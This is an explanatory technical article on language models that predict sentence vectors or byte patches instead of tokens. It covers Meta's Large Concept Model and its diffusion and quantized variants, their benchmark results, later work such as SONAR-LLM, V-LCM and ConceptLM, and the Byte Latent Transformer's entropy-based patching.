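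Both versions use the One-Tower design, but they build the vector up from zero and add one codebook entry at a time. Quant-LCM-d predicts the next entry directly, with a softmax over the 8,192 options. Quant-LCM-c predicts the whole vector by squared error. The software subtracts the sum so far to get an estimate r̂ of what is missing, then either takes the nearest entry or samples one, with probabilities that fall with distance:

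p(cᵢ) ∝ e^(−β‖cᵢ − r̂‖)

where a larger β concentrates the choice on the nearest entries.

### The 1.6B comparison

Barrault and colleagues trained all five models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, for 250,000 steps of about 229,000 sentences each. They then gave each model the true beginning of a document and tested its prediction of the next sentence. Researchers usually evaluate token models by the probability they assign to the real text, but the LCMs don't supply such a probability, so the team used other measures:

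- Distance is the squared distance between the predicted vector and the vector of the true next sentence.
- Round-trip distance is the same measure after decoding the prediction into text and encoding that text again.
- Contrastive accuracy is the share of other sentences in the batch that lie further from the prediction than the true one does.
- Paraphrasing compares the prediction's similarity to the closest preceding sentence with the true sentence's similarity to its own closest one. A value above 1 means that the prediction repeats more.
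- Mutual information measures how much the context helps GPT-2 predict the generated sentence.

For a generated sentence s with |s| tokens, mutual information is

MI = (1/|s|) · [ log p(s | previous ten sentences) − log p(s) ]

The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, but its description in words and its results fit this version. On C4, the results were:

| Model | Distance | Round-trip distance | Contrastive accuracy | Paraphrasing | Mutual information |
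|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-LCM | 0.204 | 0.261 | 69.1% | 1.964 | −0.105 |
| One-Tower | 0.279 | 0.273 | 77.1% | 2.239 | 1.110 |
| Two-Tower | 0.265 | 0.261 | 75.4% | 2.265 | 1.134 |
| Quant-LCM-c | 0.279 | 0.283 | 77.2% | 2.013 | 0.715 |
| Quant-LCM-d | 0.270 | 0.282 | 75.0% | 1.808 | 0.359 |

Base-LCM gets closest to the true vector and has the worst mutual information, as expected from the midpoint problem. In the ferry example, picking one of the two continuations at random would give an average squared distance of 2‖v‖², twice that of the useless midpoint. A low distance therefore does not mean the prediction is good when several continuations are possible.

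The round-trip results support this explanation. Decoding Base-LCM's predictions into actual sentences and encoding them again raises their distance from 0.204 to 0.261, the same as Two-Tower's. Two-Tower's distance hardly changes, which suggests that its predictions were already close to the vectors of real sentences. The pattern was similar on Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg books and a set of five-sentence stories. Base-LCM had the lowest distance and the lowest mutual information on all four datasets.

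Base-LCM's score of −0.105 means GPT-2 assigned its sentences a slightly lower probability with the context than without it. If the logarithms are natural, Two-Tower's 1.134 means the context made each token about three times as likely on average. Repetition probably accounts for some of this increase, since a sentence that restates the context is easy to predict from it, and the researchers note that the diffusion models paraphrase more. But repetition can't explain all of it, because Base-LCM's vectors were also close to earlier sentences.

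Neither diffusion model was consistently better. Both had higher mutual information than the quantized models, but there was no clear difference in contrastive accuracy between the two approaches. Barrault and colleagues suspect that the quantized models did worse because SONAR wasn't trained for quantization, so the models needed many large codebooks.

### What the noise schedule changes

The team trained Two-Tower with six other noise schedules. The two most informative were based on the sigmoid function. One concentrated training on a narrow range of noise levels, and the other spread it over a wide range. On C4, switching from the narrow schedule to the wide one raised the distance from 0.252 to 0.307, contrastive accuracy from 70.6% to 80.3%, and mutual information from 0.936 to 1.154.

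The narrow schedule thus moved the model back towards Base-LCM, with predictions closer to the true vector but worse at distinguishing it from other vectors. This is probably because the model trained less at very high noise levels, where many sentences are still possible, and at very low ones, where the prediction has to narrow to one. Two quadratic schedules gave the highest mutual information, at 1.252 each, but also slightly more paraphrasing than the cosine default. Giving some noise levels more weight in the loss didn't improve the text.

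### Writing whole stories

Predicting one sentence from the original text before it is easier than writing a whole text, because the model never has to build on its own mistakes. For a harder test, the researchers fine-tuned the models to write stories from instructions, using part of Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic texts. They also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter token model on the same data.

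ROUGE-L measures how much of a reference story's wording appears in the output in the same order. A separate model, trained to tell natural documents from copies with shuffled sentences, scores coherence.

| Model | ROUGE-L | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Base-LCM | 23.69 | 0.482 |
| Quant-LCM-d | 28.01 | 0.704 |
| Quant-LCM-c | 30.87 | 0.847 |
| Two-Tower | 33.64 | 0.938 |
| One-Tower | 33.40 | 0.968 |
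| Token model | 34.88 | 0.984 |

The ranking matches the ranking by mutual information, except that the two diffusion models swap places. Barrault and colleagues say the diffusion models are on par with the token model in coherence. The scores support this, but the coherence scale compresses differences near its top, so a small gap in scores could reflect a larger difference in the text. The parameter counts also favour the LCMs by excluding SONAR's encoder and decoder.

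An outside replication found a much larger gap. In *SONAR-LLM*, Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025) used Meta's published code to retrain Base-LCM and Two-Tower on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They trained each model at five sizes and with three random seeds, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade 512 stories. At the largest size, comparable to a token model with 900 million parameters, Base-LCM scored 2.1 for grammar and 1.2 for plot. Two-Tower scored 3.9 and 2.8, and the token model scored 9.1 and 7.0.

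This confirms that diffusion beats squared error, but the diffusion model did far worse against the token model than in Meta's test. This test used smaller models and simpler data, and the researchers were proposing a rival method that also predicts SONAR vectors, so they had less reason to make Two-Tower perform well. The measures also differ, and a model that detects shuffled sentences may overlook the bad grammar that GPT-4o was asked to grade.

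Barrault and colleagues suggest several reasons why diffusion works poorly on text. The sentences behind the vectors are still discrete, and most sentences in a large corpus occur only once, so the model rarely trains on the same target twice. In token training, softmax contrasts the right token with every other token in the vocabulary, which the researchers consider important for code and mathematics, and diffusion has no equivalent. Their model also doesn't give each candidate sentence a score, which a search for the best sequence of sentences would need.

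### Inference cost

Predicting sentences instead of tokens reduces computation mainly in attention. A document of 4,000 tokens, at 20 tokens per sentence, has 200 sentences. A token model relates about 8 million pairs of positions, while the contextualizer relates about 20,000 pairs of sentences. The denoiser attends to the context 40 times for each sentence, which adds about 800,000 pairs. The reduction grows with document length, but in a token model with 7 billion parameters, attention makes up most of the computation only at tens of thousands of tokens.

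However, the LCM takes 40 denoising steps to generate each sentence, whether the sentence has 5 tokens or 50. SONAR also has to encode the input and decode the output, and its decoder still writes one token at a time. When sentences are very short, the fixed computation for denoising is spread over too few tokens. Barrault and colleagues made a theoretical comparison with Llama 2 7B, a token model from Meta, and found that the token model needed less computation only when sentences had fewer than about 10 tokens.

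That threshold looks low for models of equal size. A transformer needs roughly two operations per parameter for each position, so Llama 2 7B needs about 14 billion per token. In an LCM of the same size, the denoiser would have some 5 billion parameters, and 40 passes would take about 400 billion operations. Llama could generate nearly 30 tokens with the same number of operations, which is more than an average sentence. The researchers' comparison combines prompt and output without reporting the length of each, and sentences in the prompt need no denoising, which would lower the threshold. The comparison also includes the 1.6B LCM, for which the same rough count gives about 7 tokens. Guidance would increase the LCM's computation because it requires two predictions at every step.

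Even without the denoising steps, the sentence model doesn't use less compute than a token model at every context length. Dragunov and colleagues estimated the compute used by a model that predicts each sentence vector in a single pass, assuming 60-token sentences and the architecture of a 600-million-parameter token model. It used less than the token model only at context lengths of about 4,096 tokens or more. For a predictor this small, SONAR's encoder and decoder, which process every token, probably account for much of the total.

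## What the Large Concept Model achieved and what followed

After the 1.6B comparison, Barrault and colleagues scaled Two-Tower up to 7 billion parameters and tested it on summarization and summary expansion, and in languages other than English. They compared it with token models of similar size from 2024. Those models are now well out of date, but the scores are still useful for comparing the two approaches at equal size.

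### Training the 7B model

The larger model has 5 contextualizer layers and 14 denoiser layers, and each of its internal vectors has 4,096 numbers, twice as many as before. The training set contained 2.3 billion documents, or 2.7 trillion tokens in 142.4 billion sentences. Training ran on 256 A100 GPUs for 124,000 steps of about a million sentences each, slightly less than one pass through the data. The team also extended the context from 128 sentences to 2,048.

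They then fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, using public datasets with 389 million sentences, of which 53 million were in answers. Only the answers counted towards the loss. Each answer ended with the sentence "End of response." as a stop signal.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest competing model in most of the tests, on about 15 trillion tokens. It trained the LCM on less than a fifth as much text, which should count in the LCM's favour where the scores are close.

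### News summaries

Besides ROUGE-L, which here compares each summary's wording with a human reference, the team used three scores from trained classifiers. Fluency is the average probability that a sentence is linguistically acceptable. Attribution (SH-4 in the paper) is the probability that the source supports everything in the summary, and coverage (SH-5) is the probability that the summary captures the main ideas. On XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, the results were:

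| Model | ROUGE-L | Fluency | Attribution | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 100 | 0.987 | 0.352 | 0.418 |
| Gemma 7B | 18.20 | 0.769 | 0.546 | 0.446 |
| Mistral 7B | 21.22 | 0.922 | 0.633 | 0.621 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.35 | 0.941 | 0.687 | 0.658 |
| LCM 7B | 23.71 | 0.683 | 0.358 | 0.284 |

The LCM matched the reference wording best but did worst on the other three measures. Results were similar on CNN DailyMail, which has longer summaries. The LCM scored higher than Llama there on ROUGE-L (36.47 to 34.97) but lower on fluency (0.767 to 0.973) and coverage (0.459 to 0.692). On both datasets, it copied three-word sequences from the article less often than Llama did, and at close to the human rate.

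Barrault and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may be biased towards text written by token models, because even the human summaries score lower than those models' summaries. This fits the fluency scores on CNN DailyMail, where the human summaries get 0.850, but not those on XSum, where the human summaries have the highest score in the table. The bias also can't explain why the LCM's summaries score lower for fluency than the human ones on both datasets.

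The human summaries in XSum score poorly for attribution, probably in large part because of how the dataset was built. Each "summary" is the article's opening sentence, which the dataset's creators removed from the text. That sentence often contains details that appear nowhere else in the article, so an accurate classifier should give it a low score.

The LCM's ROUGE-L lead may also come from its fine-tuning data. The fine-tuning followed the recipe of Flan, a public collection of instruction data that includes training examples from both news datasets. If the team kept those examples, the LCM was trained to write the opening sentences of BBC articles, which would raise its ROUGE-L score. The rival models may have been trained on the same data, since their developers disclose little about fine-tuning.

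### Long documents and expansion

LCFO is a set of 249 documents of about 5,000 words, each with human summaries at 5%, 10% and 20% of the original length. Llama was well ahead on ROUGE-L at every length:

| Requested length | ROUGE-L (LCM / Llama) | Attribution (LCM / Llama) | Coverage (LCM / Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26.88 / 37.67 | 0.628 / 0.488 | 0.196 / 0.314 |
| 10% | 29.38 / 42.85 | 0.623 / 0.486 | 0.183 / 0.310 |
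| 20% | 31.74 / 46.92 | 0.613 / 0.485 | 0.187 / 0.315 |

The gap grows with length, partly because the LCM stopped too early. Asked for 20% of the source's length, it wrote 14%. It beat Mistral at all three lengths and Gemma at the shorter two, but Mistral's outputs were always about half as long as the source, whatever length was requested. The team notes that the LCM was trained on few long documents. They also suggest that Llama's lead could come from training on the test data, or that the other two token models struggled with long inputs.

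The LCM did well on attribution. Its long summaries contained fewer unsupported claims than Llama's, though they also left out more of the important content. Barrault and colleagues cite high SH-5 scores as evidence that the LCM's summaries can be attributed to the source, but SH-5 measures coverage, on which the LCM scored low. Its attribution scores are high, so the text probably has the wrong label.

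In the expansion test, the models received a news summary and wrote a longer article from it. Llama scored higher than the LCM on ROUGE-L, with 37.76 against 30.85 on CNN DailyMail and 28.84 against 23.82 on XSum. The researchers say the goal was not to recreate the original article's facts, and they expected less overlap because SONAR's decoder tends to paraphrase. Those are fair reasons for the lower ROUGE-L scores, but they don't explain the LCM's fluency on CNN DailyMail, which fell to 0.474, compared with 0.844 for Llama. The LCM seems to write worse sentences when it has less source text to follow.

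### Summaries in other languages

The 7B model was trained only on English, but it can summarize an article in any language that SONAR encodes and decodes. The team compared the LCM with Llama 3.1 8B in 42 languages on XLSum, a multilingual set of news summaries. In the six languages that Llama officially supports, the LCM averaged 20.2 on ROUGE-L and Llama averaged 19.7. InfoQ's *Meta Open-Sources Large Concept Model, a Language Model That Predicts Entire Sentences* (2025) repeated the claim that the LCM can outperform Llama on multilingual summarization.

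English is one of the six languages, though, and it supplies nearly all of the LCM's lead. The LCM scored 23.5 in English and Llama 20.7. Over the other five languages (French, Hindi, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai), both models average about 19.5. Barrault and colleagues write in their conclusion that the LCM outperforms Llama on average over the *foreign* languages Llama supports, but their published averages are too coarse to show that. In the abstract, they also say that it outperforms existing models of the same size, but this test compared it with only one, Llama, and only on ROUGE-L. On the English data, the LCM's fluency and coverage had been much worse than its ROUGE-L score suggested.

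A tie in five languages that the predictor never trained on is still impressive. The LCM also had ROUGE-L scores above 20 in Southern Pashto, Burmese, Hausa and Welsh, and 30.4 in Vietnamese, although scores in different languages aren't comparable because ROUGE-L depends heavily on how the software splits words. Its knowledge of these languages comes from SONAR's training on translation. A more demanding comparison would have given Llama the same help by translating each article into English, having Llama summarize it and translating the summary back.

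### Predicting a plan first

The researchers also tried to make the LCM outline a text before writing it. They split documents into paragraphs of fewer than ten sentences and had Llama 3.1 8B write a short topic description for each, about 320 million in all. They then trained a One-Tower model to also predict a "break" vector, which marks the end of a paragraph, and a "plan" vector, which describes the next one. The model writes its next sentences with that plan in its context.

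Llama also graded the stories for coherence on a scale from 0 to 5. Stories written with planning averaged 2.82, compared with 2.74 for a model of the same size trained on the same data without planning. The difference is statistically significant but small, roughly an eighth of the standard deviation between stories. The same Llama model had also written the plans in the training data, so its grades may favour text structured like those plans. In a separate check, its grades agreed only moderately with human judgements.

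### What the tests left out

All the 7B tests involve summaries. There are no results for mathematics, code or multiple-choice questions, which were standard tests for token models in 2024. Barrault and colleagues think these tasks depend critically on the contrast that softmax provides and diffusion lacks.

The researchers also see a problem with long sentences, besides the discreteness of text and the rarity of repeated sentences. The number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length. A sentence of more than 120 characters could reasonably count as several concepts, but splitting it doesn't necessarily separate them. More abstract units would recur more often but might lose the names and numbers that many tasks depend on.

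Freezing the encoder is also a compromise. An encoder trained together with the predictor might suit next-sentence prediction better, but it could lose the representation space that many languages share unless all the training data were multilingual. Later projects each tried to solve some of these problems.

### SONAR-LLM: a token loss for sentence vectors

Dragunov and colleagues, most of them at the FusionBrain Lab and none at Meta, brought back the softmax. Their SONAR-LLM predicts one SONAR vector per sentence in a single pass, as Base-LCM does, but the loss comes from the words that the frozen decoder would produce:

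L = −Σₜ Σᵢ log p(sₜ,ᵢ | êₜ, sₜ,₁ … sₜ,ᵢ₋₁)

Here êₜ is the predicted vector for sentence t, and sₜ,ᵢ is the sentence's i-th token. The decoder receives the predicted vector and the true earlier tokens, and assigns a probability to the next token. The error passes back through the fixed decoder to adjust the predictor.

This changes what counts as a good prediction when there are several possible continuations. After "The ferry leaves at noon", squared error pulls the vector to the midpoint between the two possible next sentences, regardless of what the decoder produces from that point. The new loss favours a vector from which the decoder gives "Boarding" and "All" a probability of about one half each, then finishes whichever sentence it has begun. There may be no vector that makes the frozen decoder do this perfectly, but training can move the prediction towards the one that comes closest.

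SONAR-LLM did much better than the LCMs but still trailed token models. In the TinyStories test, it scored 7.1 for grammar and 5.2 for plot, compared with 3.9 and 2.8 for Two-Tower and 9.1 and 7.0 for the token model. In summarization with 1.3-billion-parameter models, its ROUGE-L scores were 18.5 on XSum and 15.5 on CNN DailyMail, compared with 12.0 and 10.1 for the diffusion LCM. The best token results were 20.2 and 19.3.

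Larger models might not close the remaining gap. Dragunov and colleagues fitted the validation loss at five model sizes to the curve L(N) = aN^(−α) + b, where N is the number of parameters and b is the loss that would remain at any size. The exponent α was 0.724 for the token model and 0.596 for SONAR-LLM, so doubling the number of parameters removes about 39% of the token model's reducible loss and 34% of SONAR-LLM's. These fits cover only small models trained on children's stories, so they are weak evidence about larger ones.

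The team also tried training the decoder along with the predictor. Validation loss fell by more than 10%, but the summaries got no better. Accuracy at retrieving exact numbers from a long text did improve, from 21.6% to 41%, though that is still poor for a model fine-tuned on the task. The gain fits the earlier finding that numbers and identifiers are among the most fragile material in SONAR.

### V-SONAR and V-LCM: adding images and video

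Meta's own follow-up focused on a strength of the LCM, its shared space for many kinds of input. In *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment* (2026), Qiu, Duquenne and Schwenk mapped images and videos into SONAR. Duquenne and Schwenk had helped build both SONAR and the LCM, and Yifu Qiu of the University of Edinburgh was an intern at FAIR.

Their encoder, V-SONAR, adds a small network on top of an existing Meta vision model and trains both so that the output for each picture or video matches the SONAR vector of its caption. They trained it first on 12 million image captions, then on 2 million synthetic video captions, and finally on 200,000 video captions checked by people. With the Omnilingual SONAR decoder, V-SONAR scored 39.0 BLEU at describing videos from Meta's PE-Video set, compared with 30.0 for the best of the rival models, which had up to 3 billion parameters.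 It did worse than most of them on VATEX, whose English captions are short. The team attributes this to training mostly on detailed captions.

The original SONAR gave clearly worse captions in the same setup. Qiu and colleagues suspect that its space has "collapsed", with the vectors crowded together, and report a total variance of 0.049 compared with 1.83 for the new version. However, these figures mostly reflect a difference of scale, because the old vectors are about six times shorter. Relative to squared vector length, the variance is about the same in both spaces (0.70 and 0.64).

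The 7B LCM could use V-SONAR's vectors even though it had never trained on images. It captioned videos somewhat worse than the best vision–language models, which are token models that also accept pictures. It summarized long videos better from the video vectors than from vectors of written captions of the same clips, which suggests that the video vectors carried visual detail the captions lacked.

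V-LCM is the same model after fine-tuning with the LCM's diffusion loss on M3IT, a multilingual collection of picture and video tasks. It beat all thirteen competing models on three sets of questions about videos, including ActivityNetQA (63.6 to 53.7). It scored only 34.1 against 57.4 on questions about images of documents, perhaps because one vector can't hold the exact text of a page.

These tests also included multiple-choice questions, which the original paper lacked. Before the fine-tuning, the LCM answered 44.7% of ScienceQA questions correctly, fewer than every rival. V-LCM reached 76.2%, ahead of seven of the thirteen rivals, the best of which scored 93.1%. A model that uses diffusion over sentence vectors can evidently learn to choose between alternatives, though the stronger token models were far better at it.

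Across 62 languages, V-LCM outscored two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters in every language except Dutch. The gains were modest in some widely used languages, such as French, and large in Burmese, Tajik and Telugu. This is broader support for multilingual transfer than the XLSum result, but V-LCM had been fine-tuned on M3IT's own training data. Such training teaches a model the style of the expected answers, which can raise its score on ROUGE-L, the measure used here again.

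### Learning the units during training

Two groups outside Meta dropped the frozen encoder. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025), in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, kept the sentence as a unit but went back to predicting tokens. Their Thought Gestalt model writes one sentence at a time and stores the hidden state at each end-of-sentence token as a vector for the whole sentence. When writing later sentences, the model can attend to the 40 most recent vectors but not to the tokens of earlier sentences.

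The only loss is ordinary next-token prediction. If a later word is hard to predict because an earlier sentence's vector left something out, the error passes back through the memory and changes how the model forms such vectors. The model never predicts a sentence vector, so the midpoint problem doesn't arise. But it lacks the LCM's main benefit, because its vectors aren't tied to other languages.

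With 85 million parameters and 50 million training tokens, the model reached a perplexity of 23.2, compared with 24.0 for a matched GPT-2. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each next token, so lower is better. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland estimate that GPT-2 would need 5 to 8% more data to match it. The gain depended on backpropagating errors through the memory. The experiment was very small, using about a fifty-thousandth of the LCM's training text.

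ConceptLM, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University, also addresses the fact that text is discrete and sentences rarely repeat. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses "concept" for a block of four tokens, much shorter than the sentences the LCM uses. The model averages the hidden states of each block and splits the result into segments, each with its own codebook of 64 learned entries. The smallest GPT-2 version has 12 segments, which allows 64¹² (2⁷²) combinations of entries.

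To predict the next block, the model gives each codebook entry a weight, computes the weighted average and adds it to the hidden states from which it predicts the following tokens. Part of the loss is a squared error on this average, so the average can blend several possibilities, as Base-LCM's predictions do. This does less harm here because the average only guides the token predictions, and the model still chooses each token using a softmax.

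When the team trained 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch, ConceptLM averaged 45.1% on nine tasks, compared with 43.5% for a GPT-2 of the same size. But ContextLM, an earlier design that predicts a continuous vector for upcoming text without codebooks, got 45.0%, so the benefit seems to come mostly from working on blocks of tokens rather than from the discrete codes. Liu and colleagues also added the method to Llama 3.1 8B and continued its training. The resulting model averaged 47.6 on four benchmarks, a negligible lead over plain Llama with the same additional training, which averaged 47.5. A version with two extra ordinary layers averaged 47.2.

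*Next-Concept Modeling* (2026) is also designed to reduce the computation diffusion requires. It generates text from coarse levels to fine ones, with very few tokens to process at the coarse levels. On XSum, it ran 31 times faster than the strongest diffusion baseline at comparable ROUGE scores, but this doesn't show whether it can compete with ordinary token models.

### How far the approach has scaled

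Barrault and colleagues wrote in 2024 that matching the leading models would take more than 70 billion parameters, along with better architecture and data. By then, token models had passed 400 billion parameters. The largest published sentence-vector models are still the 7B LCM and V-LCM. ConceptLM's 8B version is slightly larger, but it uses four-token blocks to help predict tokens rather than predicting sentence vectors.

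Improving SONAR doesn't automatically improve the models built on it. V-LCM had to use the original SONAR, even though its makers already had the better Omnilingual version, because the LCM had learned to predict vectors in the original version's space. Switching to the new version would mean retraining the LCM.

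## Byte Latent Transformer: grouping bytes without a tokenizer

The Large Concept Model replaces tokens with whole sentences. The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), which a different FAIR team published in the same month, uses smaller units. It reads and writes bytes, the units in which computers store text, and groups them into patches of varying length as it goes along. A byte has 256 possible values. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a Thai or Georgian letter takes three.

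### What a tokenizer fixes in advance

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE). It starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent sequences in a sample of text into new vocabulary entries, until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. Videau, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2025), in *From Bytes to Ideas*, point out that developers choose only the sample text and the vocabulary size. Both are fixed before the language model starts training.

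In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) trace several weaknesses to this arrangement. Models have trouble with spelling because they receive a token's number, not its letters. If "strawberry" and "strawberries" are separate entries, the model has to learn indirectly that they share their first nine letters. A vocabulary built mainly from English text also has few entries for rarer languages such as Georgian, so Georgian words split into many small pieces and take more computation. Prompts that stop in the middle of a word cause trouble too. "Hello Wor" ends in the token "Wor", but in training the model mostly saw "World" as a single token and rarely saw "Wor" followed by "ld". Typing errors cause similar trouble, because one wrong letter can replace a familiar token with several unrelated ones.

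The Coconut researchers criticized written reasoning for spending equal computation on every token, which is wasteful in ordinary text too. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru et al., 2024) gives the example of answering "Who composed the Magic Flute?" The answer's first letter is hard to predict, but after "M" the rest of "Mozart" is comparatively easy.

Feeding bytes directly into a transformer avoids most of these problems but makes the sequence at least four times longer. More efficient attention doesn't help much, because a large model does most of its computation in the small neural networks that run at every position. In tests by Videau and colleagues, a plain byte transformer with about a billion parameters trained on 47,000 bytes per second per GPU, compared with 210,000 for a similar token model. BLT reduces this computation by running the large network once per patch instead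 of once per byte.

### Where a patch begins

A separate small language model decides where the patches begin. In most of the experiments it has 100 million parameters and sees the previous 512 bytes. At each position i, it assigns a probability p to each of the 256 values v that the byte xᵢ could have. The entropy of this prediction is

H(xᵢ) = −Σᵥ p(xᵢ = v | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) · log p(xᵢ = v | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

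The BLT paper prints the formula without the minus sign, but *KazByte* (2026), which adapts the design to Kazakh, includes it. Entropy measures uncertainty. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 when the small model is certain of the byte, 2 when four values are equally likely and 8 when all 256 are.

A new patch starts at every byte whose entropy exceeds a threshold. Here is the string "ferry at noon" with a threshold of 2 and entropies invented for illustration (␣ is a space):

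| Byte | f | e | r | r | y | ␣ | a | t | ␣ | n | o | o | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Patch | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The patches are "f", "erry␣", "at␣" and "noon", so the large network runs four times for 13 bytes. With a threshold of 2.5, the first two patches would merge. Developers can therefore choose the average patch size by adjusting the threshold.

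A fixed threshold works badly on repetitive text. If all four answers to a multiple-choice question contain the same phrase, the small model predicts the later copies with very low entropy, so they fall into very long patches and get little computation. For their largest run, Pagnoni and colleagues instead started a patch wherever the entropy rose by more than a set amount from one byte to the next. They also cleared the small model's context at each new line.

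The rule for grouping bytes can't depend on later bytes, because they don't exist yet during generation. BPE would fail this requirement, since whether it makes "Wor" a token depends on whether "ld" follows.

### From bytes to patch vectors and back

The largest BLT has 8 billion parameters, with one layer in its local encoder, 32 in its latent transformer and six in its local decoder. The latent transformer has 6.4 billion parameters, compared with 20 million in the encoder's layer and 120 million in the decoder.

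The encoder starts by looking up an embedding xᵢ for each byte bᵢ. A single byte carries little information about meaning, so the encoder adds an embedding for each sequence of three to eight bytes that ends at that position:

eᵢ = xᵢ + Σₙ Eₙ[hash(bᵢ₋ₙ₊₁ … bᵢ)], for n = 3 to 8

There are far too many eight-byte sequences to give each its own embedding. A hash function therefore assigns each sequence to a row in a table of fixed size, and unrelated sequences sometimes share a row. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, the largest tables cut the loss from 0.850 to 0.826 bits per byte, a sizeable gain at this scale. The tables serve part of the purpose of a vocabulary without requiring a list of words, and the model still has access to the individual bytes.

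The encoder then uses cross-attention to combine the bytes of each patch into one vector. The latent transformer processes these vectors much as an ordinary language model processes token embeddings. The decoder combines the latent transformer's output with the byte-level vectors and assigns a probability to each of the 256 possible next bytes. In the example, the latent transformer runs once after "at␣", and the small decoder uses the result to write all four letters of "noon", one at a time.

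### What is latent about it

BLT's patch vectors are latent in the sense that they are hidden states that don't come from a fixed vocabulary. BLT is trained to predict the next byte, never a vector, and training adjusts the patch vectors only to improve the byte predictions. BLT therefore avoids the midpoint problem of sentence-level prediction.

BLT also doesn't reason in vectors. During generation, it turns each patch into bytes before starting the next one, and the encoder builds the next patch vector from those bytes. Later patches can attend to earlier ones, as in any transformer, but the latent transformer's output never becomes its next input, and the latent transformer takes no extra steps between patches. BLT therefore has to write out its steps as text to work through a maths problem.

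### Matching Llama 3 at equal compute

Perplexity is an average per token, so it can't compare models that divide text differently. Pagnoni and colleagues used bits per byte instead:

BPB = L / (n · ln 2)

where L is the total loss on a text and n is its length in bytes. They trained pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the Llama 2 dataset. In each pair, the token model and BLT had the same data and the same main transformer. The amount of data was the amount that makes the best use of a given training budget for a token model. BLT matched or beat the token models across this range. According to the team, no earlier byte-level transformer had done so.

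They then trained three 8-billion-parameter models for longer, using the same compute for each. The token model and the entropy-patching BLT each processed a trillion tokens' worth of text, about 4.5 trillion bytes. The third model, another BLT, started a new patch after each space. Its patches were longer, so it could process about 30% more text with the same compute. The benchmarks ARC and MMLU test knowledge, HellaSwag and PIQA test everyday reasoning, and MBPP and HumanEval test Python programming.

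| Benchmark | Llama 3 tokenizer | BLT, space patches | BLT, entropy patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 77.6 | 75.4 | 79.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.3 | 49.8 | 52.1 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 79.6 | 80.6 |
| PIQA | 80.7 | 81.1 | 80.6 |
| MMLU | 58.1 | 54.8 | 57.4 |
| MBPP | 40.2 | 37.6 | 41.8 |
| HumanEval | 31.1 | 27.4 | 35.4 |
| Average | 60.0 | 58.0 | 61.1 |
| Bytes per token or patch | 4.4 | 6.1 | 4.5 |

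Entropy patching scored higher on four of the seven tests, with its largest lead in programming. The token model did better on ARC-Challenge and MMLU and was 0.1 points ahead on PIQA. After training, the team lowered BLT's entropy threshold from 0.6 to 0.1, which improved its scores but made it run the latent transformer more often. BLT therefore used more compute at inference to reach these scores than the training-data average of 4.5 bytes per patch suggests. In an earlier comparison on 220 billion tokens, the token model was slightly ahead on five of the same seven tests.

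The paper's claim of up to 50% less inference compute is based on different models, whose patches average 8 bytes. They run the main transformer 45% less often than a model with 4.4-byte tokens. In bits per byte, these models fell between token models that used the Llama 2 and Llama 3 tokenizers, but the team did not report their scores on these benchmarks. The space-patching model, which was tested on the benchmarks, runs the main transformer about 28% less often and scores two points lower on average.

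### Noisy text, spelling and rare languages

To test robustness, Pagnoni and colleagues corrupted HellaSwag questions in five ways, such as deleting 10% of the characters or randomizing upper and lower case. They also used CUTE, a set of spelling and text-editing tasks. For comparison, they included Meta's Llama 3.1, which was trained on 16 times as much data.

| Test | Token model (1T tokens) | Llama 3.1 (16T tokens) | BLT (1T tokens) |
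|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag with noise | 56.9 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| CUTE, all tasks | 27.5 | 20.0 | 54.1 |
| Substituting a letter | 0.4 | 1.2 | 48.7 |
| Deleting a word | 75.5 | 84.5 | 56.1 |
| Inserting a word | 33.5 | 63.3 | 31.2 |
| Writing a word's pronunciation | 11.8 | 18.9 | 13.0 |

The noise result is strong, since BLT equals a model with far more training. The CUTE average is less reliable. Some tasks ask which of two words is closer to a third, so guessing should score about 50%, but Llama 3.1 scores zero, probably because it gave its answers in the wrong format. The token model also scores 1.1% on spelling words out, against BLT's 99.9%, although the paper notes that token models seem to know how their tokens are spelled. The researchers concede that better prompts might help the token models. BLT is worse at editing whole words, and its 19-point deficit on deletion is larger than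 the researchers' phrase "not too wide" suggests.

In translation from 27 languages into English, BLT averaged 14.0 BLEU, compared with 12.1 for the token model trained on the same data. Its advantage was largest for languages with their own scripts, such as Bengali (12.7 to 4.7) and Georgian (7.4 to 1.7), though translations with such scores are still poor. In translation out of English, BLT averaged 6.4 and the token model 5.9, but the token model was clearly better at translating into Vietnamese (28.4 to 23.7), Thai and Arabic.

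### Larger patches pay for a larger model

At two operations per parameter, a latent transformer with N parameters and patches of p bytes on average brings the cost per byte to about

2N / p + the cost of the encoder and decoder

Doubling the patch size therefore allows almost twice as many parameters for the same compute. A token model can't lengthen its tokens nearly as much, because longer tokens require a larger vocabulary and the output layer has to score every entry. Llama 3 has an embedding table four times the size of Llama 2's, but its tokens are only 19% longer.

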